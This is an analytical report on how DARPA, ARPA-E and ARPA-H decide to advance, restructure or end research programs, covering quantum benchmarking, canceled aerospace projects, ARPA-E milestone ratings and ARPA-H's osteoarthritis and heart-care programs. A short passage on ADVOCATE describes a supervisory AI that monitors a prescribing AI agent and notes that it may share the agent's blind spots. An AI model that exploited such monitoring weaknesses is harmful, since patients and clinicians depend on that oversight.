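Five of the 16 were missing from that list. Quantum Computing Report noted that two of them, Atlantic Quantum and Oxford Ionics, had been bought by other companies. The others were Alice & Bob, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Rigetti. DARPA announces which companies advance but leaves it to companies to disclose when they don't. Rigetti told investors that it was "not initially selected" but was still engaged with DARPA on Stage A. None of the three was on DARPA's list of active participants in October 2026. Their absence doesn't prove that DARPA rejected them, because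 the agency leaves out any company that has finished one stage and has no contract for the next.

A company that stops at one gate can sometimes try again. In March 2026, DARPA reopened Stage A to new entrants (*Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026). Earlier participants may also apply if they have something new to offer, but those that never got past Stage A must contact DARPA first. Even a company that expects to need until 2036 may apply if it explains what it will have achieved by 2033 and how it might go faster.

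Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the final stage through a smaller pilot program that DARPA expanded into QBI. On October 7, 2026, DARPA added Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ to that stage (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). Their qubits are, respectively, neutral atoms, electron spins in silicon, superconducting circuits and electrically charged atoms. Seven companies remained in Stage B. Their year in that stage was not quite over, and DARPA expects to promote more of them (The Vanguard USA, *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*), so it is too early to count them as failures. Google was still on the Stage A list 13 months after joining, though that stage should take six.

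DARPA would pay the six companies in Stage C a total of $1.8 billion if each received the maximum, but it has not promised to do so. IonQ says that its agreement runs through 2029 and that any money beyond the first installment depends on Congress and on further decisions by DARPA. IonQ also calls its promotion a "significant vote of confidence", but DARPA says it is not picking winners.

### The odds, and the last test

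DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will build a useful quantum computer by 2033, because different companies face different obstacles. If those obstacles are independent, six companies with only an 11 percent chance each would together have about a 50 percent chance of at least one success. Strategic Computing's vehicle, by contrast, needed every layer to work.

But the companies share some risks. If conventional computers and algorithms improve enough, the quantum machines might all work and still not be worth their cost. Microsoft will also provide Atom Computing with error-correction codes and help with algorithms, Stanciuc reports, so a flaw in those codes could harm two of the six companies.

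QBI may finish with expert judgments about machines that have not been built yet, informed by tests of smaller ones. IonQ's Stage C agreement ends four years before the 2033 deadline. IBM (2026) describes the stage as a way to determine whether a company "can build" a fault-tolerant computer, and IBM expects to deliver its first such system in 2029. Such judgments would be less convincing than a finished machine but far better than a company's own forecast. DARPA plans to share the results with other parts of the government but has not committed to publishing them in full.

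Micah Stoutimore, who now directs QBI, said in October that DARPA "increasingly" expects someone to succeed. He may be right, but his program will help decide whether anyone does.

### Three programs that ended before anything flew

DARPA can drop companies from QBI one at a time. Its aircraft and spacecraft programs usually narrow to one builder because each vehicle costs so much, so a single decision can end the whole program.

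| Program | What DARPA wanted | Money | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| XS-1 spaceplane | A reusable craft that could fly ten times in ten days, for as little as $5 million a launch | $146 million from DARPA, plus an undisclosed amount from Boeing | Boeing withdrew in January 2020, before the first flight |
| DRACO nuclear rocket | A test in space by 2027 | Up to $499 million, of which NASA was to pay up to $300 million | DARPA canceled it in 2025, before launch |
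| Liberty Lifter seaplane | A cheap seaplane that could carry as much as a large military transport and operate in rough seas | Design work and tests, but no full demonstrator | DARPA closed it in 2025, after the design phase |

The amounts for XS-1 and DRACO are the values of agreements, and DARPA may have spent much less by the time each program stopped.

XS-1 ended because its contractor left. DARPA paid three teams for early designs, then chose Boeing in 2017 to build the vehicle. The riskiest part seemed to be an engine that could fly every day, and in 2018 its maker, Aerojet Rocketdyne, fired the engine ten times in 240 hours. But in January 2020, after a detailed review that it never published, Boeing announced that it was leaving immediately and would invest in other programs instead. DARPA said the work had revealed no technical "showstoppers". Boeing was then in an expensive crisis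 over its grounded 737 MAX airliner, which may have made it less willing to spend its own money on a spaceplane.

Because DARPA shared the cost with Boeing, Boeing could end the program by withdrawing. DARPA had no other builder to turn to because it had dropped the other teams three years earlier. QBI also requires companies to spend their own money, but if one left, at least five others would remain in the final stage.

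DRACO, the nuclear rocket, is the clearest case of a program whose economics changed. A nuclear thermal rocket heats hydrogen in a reactor and expels it through a nozzle, which can produce roughly twice as much push per kilogram of propellant as a chemical rocket. That matters most when lifting propellant into orbit is expensive. Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, said in 2025 that launch prices had fallen so far that the gain no longer seemed to justify the large development cost.

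An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a nuclear rocket costs $1 billion to develop and saves 20 tonnes of propellant on each mission. If it costs $10,000 to put a kilogram into orbit, the rocket saves $200 million per mission and recovers its development cost after five missions. At $2,000 a kilogram, a rocket with the same performance saves only $40 million per mission and needs 25 missions to recover its development cost.

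DRACO also lost NASA's funding, though it is hard to say whether NASA or DARPA backed out first. NASA requested no money for the project in its 2026 budget request and attributed the cancellation to DARPA. In a joint project like this, each agency's doubts give the other a reason to leave. NASA also had its own reason to want the rocket, which was to shorten the trip to Mars, and cheap launches do less to solve that problem.

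SpaceX, which was landing and reusing its boosters while Boeing was working on XS-1, contributed greatly to the fall in launch prices. XS-1's larger goal of frequent, cheap access to space therefore advanced without DARPA's vehicle, and this progress helped make another DARPA program unnecessary.

DARPA ended its Liberty Lifter seaplane program with what it presented as a favorable technical finding. The seaplane would have flown low over the water, where the cushion of air under the wings reduces drag, and would have been built with cheaper methods from shipbuilding. Two teams began designs in 2023, and only the one led by Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing subsidiary, remained at the end. DARPA said the work had shown that such an aircraft could take off and land in high seas and that shipbuilding methods could produce it. The agency left the next steps to industry and the military.

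That explains what DARPA learned but not why it stopped. If the design was sound, the natural next step was to build a demonstrator. Perhaps the demonstrator would have cost too much, or no military service wanted to buy the aircraft. DARPA had insisted on a committed user before building its stealth prototype in the 1970s, and it would have been reasonable to do the same here.

### How often a missed target ends a program

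The stated reasons for ending these three programs were a contractor's withdrawal, a worse return on the investment and a question that DARPA considered answered. None of these reasons was a missed target, and the earlier programs in speech and pandemic medicine also include no clear example of a program that ended because it missed one.

Missed targets probably matter more to individual teams than to whole programs, since a manager can drop a team without ending the program. Leaders who have lost faith in a whole program can let it end after its current phase, without declaring that anyone failed. When DARPA says that a technology would cost too much to develop, part of that cost may come from technical problems that the teams could not solve.

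Nobody outside DARPA can work out how often this happens, because the agency does not publish a full record of its gates, with the criteria, each team's results and the reason for each decision. Companies may also keep their results private, as Boeing did with its review. Both have reasons to be tactful in public statements, since DARPA wants its research to look worthwhile and a contractor would rather say that its priorities changed than that its design didn't work. ARPA-E's internal records allow a much better count for that agency.

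### Failures that teach something

Adam Russell, an anthropologist who managed programs at DARPA and its intelligence counterpart and was the first acting head of ARPA-H, thinks agencies should plan for this problem. In his 2023 article in Issues in Science and Technology, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, he argues that an ambitious program can be valuable even when it fails, provided people can understand why. He calls this "intelligible failure". If a program fails through carelessness or low standards, nobody can tell whether it contributed anything.

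Russell distinguishes technical failures from mistakes. A technical failure occurs when a team properly tests a risky idea and finds that it doesn't work. An agency that never has technical failures may be making the mistake of choosing easy problems. Russell puts the unofficial success rate at 5 to 30 percent of programs, which is a wider range than Ranka's estimate and no better documented.

His remedy is to record what managers expect before a program starts and examine afterwards what went right and wrong. Suppose managers give each of 30 programs a 20 percent chance of success. If about six succeed, the agency understands its risks fairly well. If 20 succeed, either the managers were too pessimistic or the problems were easier than the agency claimed. The test would work best if the forecasts did not affect approval, since a manager who wants money for a program has a reason to distort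 the forecast.

Russell also wants agencies to apply the Heilmeier questions consistently, both when they approve programs and when they end them. He has seen people use the questions afterwards to justify decisions they had made by instinct. With DRACO, for example, DARPA could have written down at the start the launch price below which a nuclear rocket would no longer be worth developing. Anyone could then have checked the 2025 decision against that price.

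Agencies have an understandable reason to avoid all this. Records of failure invite criticism, and ARPA agencies have few career officials to defend them. Russell writes that an agency "can't be attacked for what it isn't set up to know". He expects that people who can't show what they learned from failure will choose safer projects. He presents this and most of his other claims about what makes these agencies work as predictions and suggests ways to test them, but nobody has yet run those tests on DARPA.

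Joshua Elliott, a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, says in the Statecraft interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that many programs should miss their goals if DARPA is taking enough risk. He adds that very few "fully fail", meaning they produce no meaningful advance. XS-1 did not fully fail by that standard, because it produced a successful engine test. But the standard is so lenient that meeting it is little evidence that the money was well spent.

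Elliott, borrowing from Russell, separates failures of knowledge, in which a manager misunderstands the problem or asks the wrong question, from technical failures, in which the manager misjudges what is possible. He gives the example of his own project to find causes and effects in large bodies of text, on which he spent $10 million to $12 million over four years. His teams built elaborate software for analyzing language. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of that software with one, which worked as well or better on the first attempt.

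Elliott blames himself for not foreseeing how fast AI would improve, but he doesn't think the original idea was flawed. As with DRACO, progress elsewhere made an expensive method less useful. Elliott could change the method and keep his goal, but DRACO couldn't, because its goal was to fly a nuclear rocket. A program can survive such a change more easily if it is defined by the problem it solves rather than by a particular machine.

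Elliott's other mistakes were taking too long to learn how to manage people and taking on too much work. He describes the strain of overseeing as many as eight programs and 14 transitions at once. A DARPA program can involve working calls five times a week and meetings of up to 200 people every six months. Managers still keep starting new programs because their terms are short.

That workload also affects who notices when a program is in trouble. Elliott says that DARPA's leaders generally review a program once a year, based on a briefing from its manager. The manager sees far more of the work than the leaders, but also proposed the program and may be busy pitching the next one. An outside test team like the one in QBI gives the leaders a second source of information, but DARPA would find the cost hard to justify for a small program.

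## What ARPA-E's records show about stopping projects

The energy agency ARPA-E let researchers study its project records, whereas DARPA keeps its own closed. The records for ARPA-E's first six years include 25 projects that it ended early, usually because they had missed milestones. Far more often, it changed the milestones and let the team continue.

The findings first appeared in the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), for which Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analyzed the records as consultants. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) explain in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* that they compiled the data during two visits to the agency and removed anything that could identify an applicant before taking the data away. Outsiders can't match a rating to a named project. Kearney discloses that he is an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E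 companies. Both researchers also co-wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* with Azoulay and others, so its account of ARPA-E is not an independent check on these results.

### A legal duty to stop

The America COMPETES Act of 2007, which created ARPA-E, makes the agency's director responsible for terminating programs that are not achieving their goals. Program directors, as ARPA-E calls its program managers, can only recommend termination. According to the National Academies, the report accompanying the act called for the director to start projects quickly and "just as quickly terminate or restructure projects" that missed their milestones. Congress expected some projects to fail, but the option to restructure left the director free to keep almost any of them going.

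ARPA-E's way of funding projects may also make them easier to continue. It commits the full cost of a project, often for three years, from a single year's appropriation, because Congress might give it nothing the next year. DARPA's budget is more secure, so it can allocate money annually. If an ARPA-E team misses a milestone in its second year, the money for the third is already set aside, and someone has to decide to withdraw it.

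### The quarterly ratings

The average ARPA-E project received $2.3 million and the largest $9.1 million, and their planned lengths ranged from six months to four years. Every quarter, the team reports its progress and meets its program director, who rates the project's technical work, cost, schedule and overall status:

- Green means that the project is on track and meeting its milestones.
- Yellow means that it has missed milestones but can recover.
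- Red means that it has missed major go/no-go milestones and may not recover.

Program directors gave an overall green rating in 55 percent of project-quarters, yellow in 38 percent and red in 7 percent. Sixty-one percent of projects never had a red quarter, but only 9 percent were green in every quarter.

These ratings are the judgment of a program director who may have designed the program and recommended the project for funding, and who can also change the milestones. BEEST, an early ARPA-E program, aimed to develop electric-car batteries that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram. Suppose a BEEST team was due to reach 200 by June but had reached only 150. The program director could rate the project yellow, or could move the deadline to December, which would put the team back on schedule without any improvement in the battery.

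At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17 percent had such changes in at least a quarter of their reporting periods, or about once a year. The true figures are probably higher, because ARPA-E's database did not separately record changes to a milestone's target or date. Program directors sometimes made later milestones harder when a team had met the earlier ones comfortably.

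Goldstein and Kearney found that milestone changes and ratings were correlated, but could not determine which caused the other. ARPA-E did not systematically record why it changed milestones, so it is impossible to tell how many green ratings came from better results and how many from easier targets.

### How many projects ARPA-E stopped

The 2017 assessment is inconsistent about the share of projects that ended early. It says that 25 of 440 completed projects did, or about 6 percent. But it also says that 234 of the 471 projects ARPA-E had started were completed by the end of 2015. The 440 probably includes projects that were still running. If all 25 terminated projects were among the 234, the rate was about 11 percent.

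Even the higher rate suggests that program directors were patient. Since 61 percent of projects were never red, 39 percent were red at least once, or about 91 of 234 projects or 172 of 440. All but three of the terminated projects, 22 in total, ended on a red rating. ARPA-E therefore stopped between an eighth and a quarter of the projects that ever turned red.

A rule that ended any project after two red quarters in a row would have stopped many more projects, probably most of those that ever turned red, because about two-thirds of red projects were still red a quarter later. The 2017 committee opposed such a rule because a project can fall behind for reasons unrelated to the research, such as the lead scientist's illness. Some projects recovered from consecutive red quarters and ran to their planned end.

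Of the 25 terminated projects, 22 ended with a red rating, but the rating may partly reflect the decision to stop. The same official rates a project and recommends its termination, and is unlikely to rate it green after deciding to stop it. Still, the committee says missed milestones were the most common reason for ending a project early. DARPA gave other reasons for ending its spaceplane, nuclear rocket and seaplane, but those were whole programs rather than single projects.

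A count of canceled projects is hard to interpret without knowing why they were canceled. The Department of Energy as a whole canceled 345 projects in 2025, a number the EFI Foundation (2026) calls unprecedented. The administration was redirecting energy policy through 17 executive orders at the time, so the count alone is not evidence that the teams had missed their targets.

### What happened to a project after a red quarter

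The National Academies published the percentage of projects with each rating that had each rating a quarter later.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red project had a 66 percent chance of staying red for another quarter. If each quarter is independent of the ones before, it had about a 44 percent chance (0.66 × 0.66) of staying red for two more quarters, and about a 56 percent chance of leaving red at least once in that time. Most of these recoveries were partial. The same table implies that only about 13 percent of red projects would be green two quarters later.

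The 56 percent is probably too high, because the table has no column for termination. A project that ARPA-E ends has no rating in the next quarter, so its last red quarter presumably drops out of the calculation. Suppose 100 red quarters were followed by another rating, 66 of them by red and 34 by something better, and another 10 were followed by termination. The chance of recovering in the next quarter is then 34 out of 110, or 31 percent, and the chance within two quarters falls from 56 to 49 percent.

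If the 234 completed projects lasted an average of ten quarters, an invented but plausible figure, they had about 160 red quarters in total, and 22 of those were the last before a termination.

The assumption of independence is also generous, because a project that has been red for a year is probably in worse trouble than one that turned red last month, and the table combines them. A manager deciding whether to continue a project would want to know how long it had been red and why.

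ARPA-E's project ratings worsened more often than they improved, with roughly 15 declines for every 10 improvements, as one would expect if most projects begin on schedule and run into trouble later. In 100 typical project-quarters, about 12 of the 55 green projects would turn yellow or red, and 3 of the 38 yellow ones would turn red. About 8 yellow projects would turn green, and 2 of the 7 red ones would improve. The 2017 committee observes that ratings were more likely to improve than to worsen, and gives the example of yellow projects, which turned green 21 percent of the time and red only 8 percent. This is misleading about projects in general, because more than half of all ratings were green, and a green project can only stay where it is or get worse.

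### Changing the budget or the schedule

ARPA-E can change a project's budget or schedule without stopping it. On average, it increased a project's budget by $0.2 million, or about 9 percent of the average award, and extended its schedule by half a year. Azoulay and colleagues also found that budget increases were more common than cuts.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, describe these choices as real options, meaning that the agency can later abandon, shrink or expand a project but doesn't have to. They found that program staff often changed projects, especially project schedules, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. They argue that managing projects this way reduces the risk of the whole portfolio, so the agency can choose riskier projects.

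Suppose a project costs $1 million in its first year and $2 million after that, and has a one-in-five chance of producing something worth $12 million.

- If the agency has to pay for the whole project, it loses an average of $0.6 million (0.2 × 12 − 3).
- If the first year shows whether the project will work and the agency can stop it then, it gains an average of $1 million (0.2 × 10 − 1).
- If the agency also mistakenly stops half of the projects that would have worked, the gain disappears (0.1 × 10 − 1).

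The option to stop a project can make it worth funding when it otherwise wouldn't be, but only if the manager can tell which projects to stop. Managers therefore have good reason to be patient with a project rated red when the cause of its trouble is unclear.

ARPA-E takes risks when it chooses projects. In their 2024 paper, Goldstein and Kearney found that program directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, particularly if at least one reviewer strongly supported them. Program directors were also more likely to choose proposals that reviewers described as "creative". Projects that won funding despite low scores did as well on short-term measures as the others. This is encouraging evidence about how ARPA-E chooses projects, but it doesn't show whether the agency stopped the right ones.

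The best evidence on that question comes from projects that ARPA-E cut back. Goldstein and Kearney found in 2020 that projects with a shortened schedule or a reduced budget were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up a similar size. For example, a project cut from three years to two would be less likely to produce such outputs than one planned for two years from the start.

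The finding is consistent with the obvious explanation, that program directors correctly identified the weaker projects, but does not prove it. The cut itself may also have worsened the results. A team that expected three years may have spent the first two building equipment and planned to publish in the third, while a team with a two-year plan would have started writing earlier.

### When the program director leaves

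Most ARPA-E projects last two or three years and start well into a program director's three-year term, so they often continue after the director who started them leaves. In ARPA-E's records, 70 percent of projects had at least one change of program director, and 21 percent averaged at least one change every two years.

The 2017 committee found no evidence that changing a project's director did any harm. Goldstein and Kearney compared projects with and without a change, controlling for the type of organization, the size of the initial award and the planned length. A change of director was not significantly related to early termination or to whether the project ended green or red. Projects that changed directors were more likely to file a patent application.

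This is better evidence than the history of Strategic Computing, where several leaders left and much else went wrong at the same time. ARPA-E's directors usually leave because their terms end, so their departures probably have little to do with how any one project is going. The agency also employs technical contractors who help a new director take over.

With only 25 terminations, even a fairly large effect could go undetected. A new director also takes over the ratings and might be stricter or more lenient than the last. The patent finding may partly reflect extra time, because the comparison adjusted for a project's planned length but apparently not for later extensions. A project extended by a year had more time both to change directors and to file a patent.

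ARPA-E's projects are also easier to hand over than Strategic Computing's were, because most of them can succeed or fail separately. Even if frequent turnover is harmless at ARPA-E, it may damage a program whose parts all depend on one another.

### What the data cannot show

ARPA-E's records show what managers did but can't establish whether it was right, because nobody knows what would have happened to the 25 terminated projects if they had continued. To find out, the agency could continue a randomly chosen half of a group of doubtful red projects, but it would have to spend public money on projects its own experts wanted to stop. The 2017 committee did not propose such an experiment and thought creating any control group for a government program would be extremely difficult.

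Another problem is that the records end in 2015, when the agency was only six years old, and new energy technologies can take decades to spread. The geothermal company Fervo received ARPA-E support as early as 2019 and became a public company in 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Here's one federal clean power program Trump hasn't destroyed yet* (2026). A final rating after three years would have been too early to show whether its technology mattered.

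Applying these results to DARPA is also risky. At the time of the 2017 assessment, DARPA had about ten times ARPA-E's budget and could support a group of related technologies for decades. It also had a likely customer in the military, while an ARPA-E team has to find its own. Azoulay and colleagues expect the ARPA model to work well in energy, so it may do worse in other fields.

### The second review

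The National Academies released a second review of ARPA-E in August 2026. Under its statement of task, the committee was to examine how the agency manages projects with staff on limited terms, and could recommend closing ARPA-E. The committee instead recommended reliable funding and an increase from about $40 million to $120 million a year for a program that helps past award winners bring their technologies to market.

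This review compares companies that won awards with companies that applied and did not get them. The winners later obtained more patents and more outside funding, according to the Academies' announcement, Lowry's *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation and Should Be Reliably Funded* (2026). Mother Jones adds that the agency's roughly $4 billion had led to more than $20 billion in additional funding and over 1,400 patents. In about 40 percent of cases, other companies then tried to copy the technology.

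Comparing winners with rejected applicants is better than having no comparison, but ARPA-E did not choose the winners at random. If its program directors are good at spotting promising companies, the winners would have done better even without the money. The comparison is also between companies that received an award and companies that did not, so it does not show whether ARPA-E was right to stop some of the projects it funded.

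Prochaska (2026), the agency's director, reports in *Unlocking the next source of US energy dominance* that nearly 270 of ARPA-E's 1,700 projects since 2009, or about 16 percent, attracted private follow-on funding, raising more than $15.2 billion in total. This pattern is normal for risky research, and it means the agency's financial record depends heavily on a minority of projects. If an agency stopped even a few of those by mistake, it could lose more than it saved by stopping many weak ones.

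Private investment is also an imperfect measure of whether ARPA-E is achieving its purpose. Nelson (2021) examined how people had described the agency's purposes and results, and warned that federal research programs often report measures that do not necessarily imply any public benefit. A company can raise a lot of money without reducing emissions or energy imports, which are two of the goals the law sets for the agency.

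Goldstein has since worked on a study of ARPA-E's start-up companies, published in *Nature Energy*. She told Physics Today, in *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, that critics were wrong to assume that high-risk projects would do worse than safer ones. ARPA-E objected that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university research it had funded. An agency's apparent success can depend heavily on which companies researchers count.

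The people who decide whether to stop a project have also changed since 2015. The 2026 committee found that ARPA-E had shifted toward hiring people late in their careers and people from national laboratories, and away from people who had worked only in industry. Most program directors had never held a role at a start-up. These directors may be more or less willing to end a project than their predecessors were, and we can't tell which from the older records.

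The committee also wanted ARPA-E to publish more about what it learned from projects that missed their milestones. This would be useful only if the agency recorded why it changed milestones and why it continued or ended projects. The 2017 committee had found that ARPA-E did not systematically record its reasons for changing milestones.

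## ARPA-H: programs run by milestones and programs ended for other reasons

ARPA-H's first program, NITRO, aims to make arthritic joints heal themselves. The agency published its targets in 2023, chose five teams in 2024 and moved three to a second phase in April 2026. In the meantime, the government ended three other ARPA-H programs. It cited the administration's priorities and did not say that any of the three had missed a milestone.

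### How healing a joint became a specification

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage that cushions a joint and damages the bone underneath. About 32 million Americans have it, and no existing treatment reverses it. Doctors manage the pain for as long as they can, then often replace the joint with a metal and plastic one that ARPA-H expects to last only 10 to 15 years.

In ARPA-H's *Novel Innovations for Tissue Regeneration in Osteoarthritis (NITRO)* (2023), the call for proposals, the agency divided the problem into three technical areas:

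- Bone: an injection that regrows the bone beneath the cartilage.
- Cartilage: one treatment injected into a single joint, and another that travels through the bloodstream to reach many joints.
- Knees: a replacement made of living tissue, for patients with nothing left to regrow.

A team that took on bone also had to take on cartilage, because doctors should be able to use the treatments together. ARPA-H refused to consider anything that would merely slow the disease. The main targets were these:

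| | Injections for bone and cartilage | Living knee |
|---|---|---|
| State of the joint | Back to "Grade 0", with no sign of arthritis, from any stage of the disease | Carries as much load as the patient's other knee, with no permanent hardware |
| Recovery | Full function within 3 months | Full function within 4 to 6 weeks, and stable for at least 12 months |
| Success rate | At least 85% | At least 85% |
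| Pain | Below 3 on a 10-point scale | No target |
| Practicality | Ideally no more than one dose a year | Made in under 24 hours from donor cells, or under 30 days from the patient's own |

The agency also wanted the treatments to cost at most a quarter of what patients and insurers pay for osteoarthritis care now.

ARPA-H let applicants choose their methods but was strict about numerical targets. One applicant argued that a knee grown from donor cells might be sturdier if making it could take longer than 24 hours. ARPA-H replied in its *NITRO Frequently Asked Questions* that it must take less than 24 hours, that every performer had to meet every metric, and that the timeline would not change.

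### What would count as failure

NITRO gives each team 24 months to develop a treatment and 36 months to test it, first in animals and then in people. ARPA-H pays for the work in separate periods, so it can end a team's work by not funding the next period. Teams report to the program manager every month.

| Point of decision | When | What would stop a team |
|---|---|---|
| End of phase 1 | After 24 months | Failure to show regeneration in cells or small animals |
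| Go/no-go gate in phase 2 | 12 months later | Unsatisfactory results in large animals, or failure in any of the safety studies needed before a human trial |
| Start of human trials | About 18 months into phase 2 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not let the trial go ahead |
| First human trial | The last 18 months | The treatment is unsafe, or does not work in people as it did in animals |

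At the phase 2 gate, ARPA-H may also drop a team that misses its targets for fair access. Each team had to employ a full-time "equity officer", hold at least five sessions with patients and plan how insurers would cover the treatment.

The FDA's role means that an agency outside ARPA-H's control evaluates the program. The tests before that evaluation are less firm than the numbers make them look. When ARPA-H wrote the specification, researchers had not agreed on which large animal best imitates human osteoarthritis. ARPA-H organized a symposium to choose one by the summer of 2025, so the teams began designing treatments before they knew which animal the treatments would be tested on.

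The schedule for the living knee is also tight. The implant must stay stable for 12 months, but the gate comes 12 months into the phase. A team would have to operate on its test animals on the first day to have a full result by then, so ARPA-H will probably have to decide on incomplete evidence.

The chance that a less effective treatment meets the 85 percent target depends heavily on the size of the trial, which ARPA-H expects to involve 20 to 100 patients. With 20 patients, a treatment passes if it works in at least 17. A treatment with a true success rate of 75 percent has about a 23 percent chance of doing so. With 100 patients, its chance of passing falls to about 1 percent. First human trials are usually small because their main purpose is to check safety, so a pass would be weak evidence that a treatment works as often as ARPA-H wants.

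One target was precise but badly founded. ARPA-H wanted about 20 percent of trial participants to be Native American or Alaska Native, give or take 5 percent, and said its figures for each group reflected the distribution of arthritis in the United States. But these groups are only a few percent of the population, so they can't make up a fifth of the patients. The figures seem to be based on how common arthritis is within each group, without accounting for the group's size. There are good reasons to recruit heavily from communities with high rates of a disease, but that is a different goal from matching the patient population.

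### NITRO's first gate

ARPA-H announced that Duke University, Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Colorado Boulder led the teams working on bone and cartilage. Columbia University and Case Western Reserve University led the two knee teams. The teams took different approaches, as they are meant to under the ARPA model. Duke was developing slow-release drugs, Washington University was working on "smart" cells, and Colorado was working on engineered materials.

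Stopping a team after the first phase could save millions of dollars. Case Western Reserve University was to receive $20.4 million in the first phase and another $27.3 million if it met its milestones. Duke's first award was $13 million, and Duke Health says the next phase could bring up to $12.5 million more. Colorado could receive up to $33.5 million in all and Washington University up to $31 million, according to WashU's *Award of up to $31 million supports development of osteoarthritis treatment*.

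On April 6, 2026, ARPA-H advanced the Duke, Colorado and Columbia teams in NITRO. Ross Uhrich, who had launched the program and promised its results, was still managing it.

The results in animals are promising. Colorado's injection returned arthritic joints to a healthy state within four to eight weeks, according to CU Boulder's *A simple shot shows promise to reverse osteoarthritis within weeks* (2026), and the team's second treatment filled holes in cartilage and bone. Duke reports "near-normal" joint tissue and fewer signs of pain. Columbia has built a 3D-printed scaffold filled with living cells that should grow into bone and cartilage as the scaffold dissolves. All of these methods had been tested only in small animals, according to HealthDay's *Scientists test new ways to regrow joints damaged by arthritis* (2026), and Colorado had yet to publish its findings in a peer-reviewed journal.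 Uhrich's claim that self-healing joints are "quickly becoming a reality" is premature, because many treatments that work in small animals fail in people.

ARPA-H announced the three successful teams without mentioning the other two, Washington University and Case Western, which most likely missed their milestones. Uhrich had said in the Arthritis Foundation's *A Visionary Approach to OA*, "If they aren't meeting our metrics, they won't continue in the program." But ARPA-H has also told potential applicants in a presentation that its reviews let it concentrate money on the most effective approaches, so a team could have met its targets and still lost out to a better one. Knowing which happened would help researchers elsewhere who might want to try smart cells or a modular knee.

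ARPA-H also seems to have applied its rules flexibly. Every bone and cartilage team was supposed to develop a treatment that travels through the bloodstream. The two Colorado treatments that the agency described in April both go directly into the joint, and UCLA, Duke's partner, says theirs is the only team with three treatments selected for more funding. So Colorado apparently advanced without one of the required treatments. That may have been sensible, since a good injection for a single joint would help millions of people. ARPA-E's managers often did something similar when they changed a milestone and let a team continue.

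ARPA-H dropped two of NITRO's five teams, a much larger share than the 6 to 11 percent of projects that ARPA-E ended early. But five teams are too few for a fair comparison, and NITRO had a scheduled point at which ARPA-H could stop paying, whereas ARPA-E usually committed a project's full cost at the start.

The first human trials are now due slightly later than ARPA-H first planned. Its 2023 schedule implied a start in spring 2027, but by the time it chose the teams, it expected the first trials in 2028. UCLA now expects to enroll patients in October 2027, according to UCLA Health's *One step closer to reversing osteoarthritis*. Columbia's trials should follow in 2028 if its animal tests succeed, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Can This “Living Knee” Revolutionize Joint Replacement?*

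### ADVOCATE, an AI agent for heart patients

In September 2026, ARPA-H awarded contracts under ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million program to build an AI agent that cares for people with heart failure between appointments. Nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist, and patients often wait a long time for medication changes. The agent would talk to patients at any hour, provide some care by itself and call in human staff when necessary. Its tasks would include writing and changing prescriptions, according to the American Hospital Association.

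Three companies are building competing versions. Atman Health is combining a voice interface with software that makes clinical decisions from medical evidence, and Tempus AI is extending an app that patients already use. Updoc is separating the part that talks from the part that has authority to act. In its design, a language model might propose a higher dose of a diuretic for a patient with swollen ankles, but the change would take effect only if it satisfied rules written by clinicians.

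A fourth group will build a "supervisory agent", a second AI system that monitors the first. The American Hospital Association (2026) reports that ARPA-H also sought health systems to help develop the technology and use it with their own patients. The supervisory agent could check far more conversations than human staff, but if it relies on a similar language model, it may miss the same mistakes.

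The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will assess how well the companies' systems perform and what happens to the patients, and the FDA must decide whether to authorize the product. The companies will also work with ARPA-H on shared evaluation standards, so they will help set some of the criteria for judging their own work, as members of the speech teams did in 1971, but this time outsiders will do the judging.

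ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million in ADVOCATE's first year, 54 percent of the program's total. If that year goes badly, the agency may have as little as $29 million left to withhold. DARPA's quantum program, by contrast, reserves its largest payments for companies that have passed two earlier stages.

ARPA-H hopes the technology will eventually extend beyond heart failure and help treat "all chronic conditions", according to NJIT's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Proposers' Day Special Notice*. But authorization for one disease would not automatically let the agent treat another, so each added disease should bring a new review.

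### The three programs ended in 2025

The government ended ARPA-H programs on hospital cybersecurity, AI for medical imaging and preventive care in 2025. BioSpace's *Former DARPA Official Jackson Named ARPA-H Head* reports that the cuts came in August and canceled about $150 million of research, roughly a tenth of the agency's annual budget. That figure comes from Politico, which relied on eight anonymous sources.

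A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services said that ARPA-H constantly evaluates its work to ensure it is "aligned with Administration priorities" and with the agency's role among other funders of research. This general statement included no explanation of what was wrong with any of the three programs.

There is no public evidence that any of them had missed a milestone. ARPA-H does not publish its reviews, so some teams may have been behind schedule. But the department did not cite missed targets, which would have been the easiest reason to defend.

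The administration's priorities do not fully explain the choices either. ARPA-H began under President Biden with an emphasis on cancer and on health problems that companies had little commercial reason to tackle. *ARPA-H Emerges As Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding And Staffing Fluctuations* (Chun, 2026) describes a turn toward chronic disease and AI under President Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Preventive care seems to fit the focus on chronic disease, and AI for medical imaging seems to fit the focus on AI. Five months after the cuts, ARPA-H opened ADVOCATE to applicants and presented it as part of the White House's AI Action Plan, so the administration clearly had no objection to medical AI in general.

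The agency's role among other funders may be a better explanation. ARPA-H asks about every new program why nobody else would do the work, and many companies already sell AI for reading medical images. Officials could reasonably have asked the same question about existing programs, but if they did, they have not published their answers.

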